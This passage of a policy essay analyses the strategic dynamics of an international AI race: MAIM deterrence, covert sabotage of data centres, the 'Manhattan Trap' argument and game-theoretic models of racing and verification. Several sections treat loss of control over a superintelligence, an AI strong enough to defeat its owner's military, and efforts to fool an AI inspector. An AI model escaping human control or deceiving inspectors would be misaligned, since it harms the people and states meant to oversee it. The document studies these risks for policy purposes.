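| *p* is 0.1 or 0.4, equally likely | 0.25 | 25 | Wait |

Openness therefore helps a leader whose project is fairly harmless and exposes one whose project is not. The rival gains from better information in both cases. In the third row, a rival that learned the truth before deciding would attack only half the time, and its expected loss would fall from 30 to 20.

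Pruet and colleagues argue that a rival has less reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually than if they arrive abruptly, and the formula supports this too. With gradual gains, the rival might lose 25 instead of 100 by falling behind, and no value of *p* could then justify an attack that would lose it 30. In 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, far short of the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. A well-informed rival would probably put *p* well below the threshold today, but a rival might be poorly informed and overestimate it.

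### Unclear red lines

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Satellite photos can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a successor model. Governments with the same evidence may therefore reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

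Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies to fill this gap. They say a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may have been true when they wrote it, but stolen messages would not resolve the question if the developers themselves are unsure. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency could hardly be more certain.

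MAIM's red line is also vague, because it depends on when a rival finds a project "destabilizing". A vague line can still deter, since a leader who does not know where it lies may keep well away from it, but it can also lead to a mistaken attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training a record-breaking model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state might fire missiles at the building and risk a nuclear war.

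They also argue that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will not expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who worked on Maven, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Rendall and colleagues think such disbelief lowers the risk of a preventive attack for now. But it would also make MAIM's threat useless as a deterrent, so the two sides could come to fear each other before agreeing on any rules.

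### Whether sabotage would work

In the formula, an attack always works. Suppose instead that the rival can choose between an open attack, which reduces its payoff by 30 and certainly stops the project, and secret sabotage, which reduces its payoff by only 5 but has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project. At an estimated *p* of 0.35, sabotage gives an expected gain of 5.5 and open attack a gain of 5, so the rival would slightly prefer sabotage. If better security cuts the chance of successful sabotage to 10 per cent, sabotage is worse than doing nothing, and the rival's best choice is the open attack.

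Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of roughly this outcome. Frontier projects may use large numbers of AI agents to fix their own security flaws, which would make hacking and secret tampering much harder and leave deterrence dependent on missiles alone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want AI companies to protect their weights better against terrorists and thieves, and many of those measures would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

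The threat to hack is also hard to make convincing. A rival can't show that it can get into a laboratory without helping the laboratory keep it out, a problem states also face with other clandestine capabilities. The secret software flaws it would need may last only months now that people are also using AI to find them. A state might therefore use its means of sabotage early, before they stop working, instead of holding them as a deterrent.

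Even successful sabotage might only cause a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Stuxnet worm as a model for secret sabotage, but it didn't end Iran's nuclear programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI also improves through better methods and chips, which progress without a giant data centre. As training gets more efficient, or as developers learn to spread it over many sites, there will be fewer targets worth hitting. The threat is also less mutual than its name implies, because the United States has so much more computing capacity than China that it could more easily carry on after losing a data centre.

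Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that delay is enough. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use the time to agree on inspections. Missiles would still work if hacking failed. An Iranian drone hit an Amazon data centre this year, although Iran was already at war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. In the early 1960s, when China was far weaker and had no bomb, Washington seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme but decided against it.

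They also say the threat should be taken seriously, because in the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from gaining an advantage. A government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself explosively. That is probably the right balance, since missile strikes on data centres look very unlikely at today's pace of progress, while secret tampering is quite plausible and outsiders might never hear of it.

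This makes it hard to test the claim that MAIM already exists. The main Chinese response that outsiders can document is copying American models, which brings China closer to the frontier but does not slow the leader. Beijing may not think any American project is close to giving the United States dominance over China. If it has tampered with one, the developer may have blamed the damage on an ordinary fault.

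### Whether AI would upset nuclear deterrence

MAIM also assumes that a lead in AI could leave a nuclear power defenceless. The usual fear is that AI would find hidden missile submarines, track mobile launchers or guide an impenetrable missile defence. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, *p* is close to zero and there is little for sabotage to prevent.

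Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is decisive. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, and a follower can steal or copy models to stay close. The leader would also need factories that could build enough weapons to use its advantage. On this view, an eight-month lead matters militarily but falls far short of domination.

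These arguments are good reasons to expect that no one will achieve domination soon, but weaker reasons to expect states to stay calm, because a frightened government acts on its own estimate of *p*. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach human-level AI first. People who favour such a race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that, if both are true, racing is self-defeating.

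If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger, and they find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might hide the project, but data centres, power lines and missing researchers would reveal it. The rival might expect to win, but it would expect this only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Spying does not remove the danger either, because a rival whose spies get in can keep up, and one whose spies are shut out has more reason to attack.

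A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. An advantage over every other military would probably require a very sudden leap in ability, which is when control is hardest. An AI that could defeat any foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Even a controllable superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. The United States might then lose its democracy, which it had entered the race to protect.

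Katzke and Futerman therefore reject the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They see a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. In their example, one state's results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
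| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, so even quite weak trust could be enough.

This result depends mostly on the low value of 2 for racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing, but before they count the benefits of cooperation, they rate racing alone as highly as mutual restraint. Under that ranking, a state with any doubt that its rival will show restraint does better by racing, so they rely on agreements and deterrence to change the choice. Someone who thinks the winner could probably avoid war, keep control and preserve democracy would rate racing alone higher still, which would make the choice a prisoner's dilemma again.

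Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could reasonably choose to race. For example, the United States might estimate a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance, if it holds back, that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If those outcomes are equally bad, racing is the smaller risk. An agreement that reduced the risk from China to below 10 per cent would make holding back the safer choice.

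Katzke and Futerman's argument succeeds against people who want to race because superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker against a government that only wants a useful lead in AI, and they accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. That distinction is becoming harder to apply, since a company that automates its research to build better products may also be moving toward superintelligence.

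### What the formal models add

Economists and philosophers have since tried to work out more exactly when rivals would hold back. They disagree, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between racing and pausing. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for everyone. At that risk, even a state certain to win would expect a net loss if it considered a catastrophe more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe victory is good. A mutual pause can then be in both states' interest. The danger of a race is greatest when the two states are nearly level. When one is clearly ahead, the leader may want to pause while the follower keeps racing for a small chance to overtake it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible can make pausing more attractive,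 because neither state is sure there is anything to win.

This result depends on how bad leaders believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that concern is growing, but these are weak evidence of what presidents think. Rendall and colleagues record President Trump still saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

The economist David Tan reaches a much bleaker result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), finding that a greater catastrophe does not deter a race if both sides would suffer it equally. Suppose whoever deploys the first superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Without a disaster, the first state gains 100 and the second gets nothing. A state that deploys first can expect −120, while one that lets its rival deploy first can expect −200.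 It therefore deploys, although it expects to lose. Raising each side's loss to 10,000 makes both results far worse, but deploying first is still better by 80.

Tan calls the conditions in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The conclusion depends on the rival deploying anyway and the winner taking nearly everything. If both states could wait, each would get zero, which is better than either result in the example. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and can settle on cooperation if they fear disaster more than they value being first. Tan's model is therefore a better guide to the last months of a race than to a period when governments can still talk. The model's remedies include sharing the prize, which states could in principle promise each other by treaty.

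Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Running ahead of safety creates a risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Which outcomes are possible depends on the risk from racing:

- At low risk, both companies race.
- At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
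- At high risk, restraint can last and an unconditional race cannot.

The boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the companies' top speed, *α* is how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, and *β* is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *β* rises to 1.9, the lower boundary falls to 0.05. Rivals who care mostly about their relative position gain little by speeding up together, so restraint becomes possible at almost any level of risk, though a race is possible too.

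Fudenberg and Koh's model covers companies, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. When the two sides start unequal, they often reach restraint by the leader slowing down while the follower catches up. Companies might accept that for profit, but a state that fears domination would find it very hard to give up its lead.

### Hidden progress and the time it takes to notice

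Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens when companies keep new models internal before deploying them. At intermediate risk, restraint holds only if this lag is short enough. A company that secretly speeds up gains a head start equal to the lag multiplied by (1 − *g*). If outsiders see a model six months after its developer does, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed (*g* = 0.5), a company that cheats can get three months ahead before anyone responds.

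Rivals can tolerate a longer lag when the danger is greater. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk whenever AI runs ahead of safety, the tolerable lag becomes about seven times longer as the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Rivals who fear disaster more therefore need to see less of each other's work. The model assumes that both sides know how great the danger is, although nobody does.

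Learning that a rival is keeping its promise gives a state a reason not to speed up. Earlier research on races seems to point the other way, but it concerns learning where a rival stands. A state that learns a rival is close behind may speed up and cut corners out of fear. Inspections should therefore concentrate on compliance with agreed limits and reveal as little as possible about each side's exact position.

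### Fielded systems and hidden research

An openly fielded system probably alarms a rival less than hidden research of similar power, because the rival can watch the system work, see where it fails and prepare a countermeasure. In the Iran war, for instance, Chinese analysts saw the limits of American military AI as well as its strengths. They could therefore estimate the formula's *p* more precisely for Maven than for anything inside an American laboratory.

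However, this reassurance hardly covers the models the leader keeps back. Beijing learned little from Maven about the models that American companies had not released. A careful rival would know that a state could field a weaker model openly while automating research with a stronger one.

Some fielded AI systems would alarm a rival more than any laboratory would. If the United States used AI to track Chinese missile submarines, China would immediately have to worry about losing its deterrent, whereas a research project might give it years to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI in military command could turn a small error into a "flash war" before people could intervene. Openness therefore reassures a rival only if what it sees is less threatening than what it had imagined. To reassure rivals about its internal research, a state would have to show them some of it.

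### What verification could change

An inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it weakens the state. Katzke and Futerman take this problem from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on arms control. The problem is especially awkward under MAIM, because an inspector who learns how a data centre is cooled and guarded also learns how to sabotage it.

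Inspection is easiest when the dangerous activity looks different from ordinary business and plays little part in the economy or the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but in 2024 they thought a superintelligence project would meet both. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on it until it was finished. They suggested keeping its chips away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would not see military secrets.

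That hope looks weaker now. Anthropic's Claude models serve paying customers, help develop their own successors and were part of Maven. The research that rivals might most want to stop therefore uses the same models as a commercial business, and probably many of the same chips. Inspectors could still count the chips in a building, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

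Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI carry out this part of an inspection by examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the facility was creating a forbidden model. The AI could then be erased, so unlike a human inspector, it could not leak secrets afterwards. Both sides would first have to trust it, and the side being inspected would have a strong incentive to try to fool it. Hendrycks and colleagues call the idea speculative, and governments seem unlikely to stake their survival on it soon.

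Evaluators already work inside companies, which is a more modest step. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR as an example of how outsiders could shorten the time between a model's creation and its discovery by others. But China has little reason to rely on an American non-profit whose access and published evidence depend on the company it is inspecting. A similar arrangement between the two countries would need inspectors that both had chosen and neither could expel as soon as they found something.

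Inspections would also have to get faster as AI research does. If progress doubles in speed, a violator that goes unnoticed for three months can make as much progress as it would have made in six at the old pace. Tan finds that verification can slow a race during development but adds a danger near the end, when a state close to finishing may be tempted to break out of the agreement and finish before anyone can react. Inspectors would be most useful while the remaining steps still take longer than it takes them to notice a violation and governments to respond.
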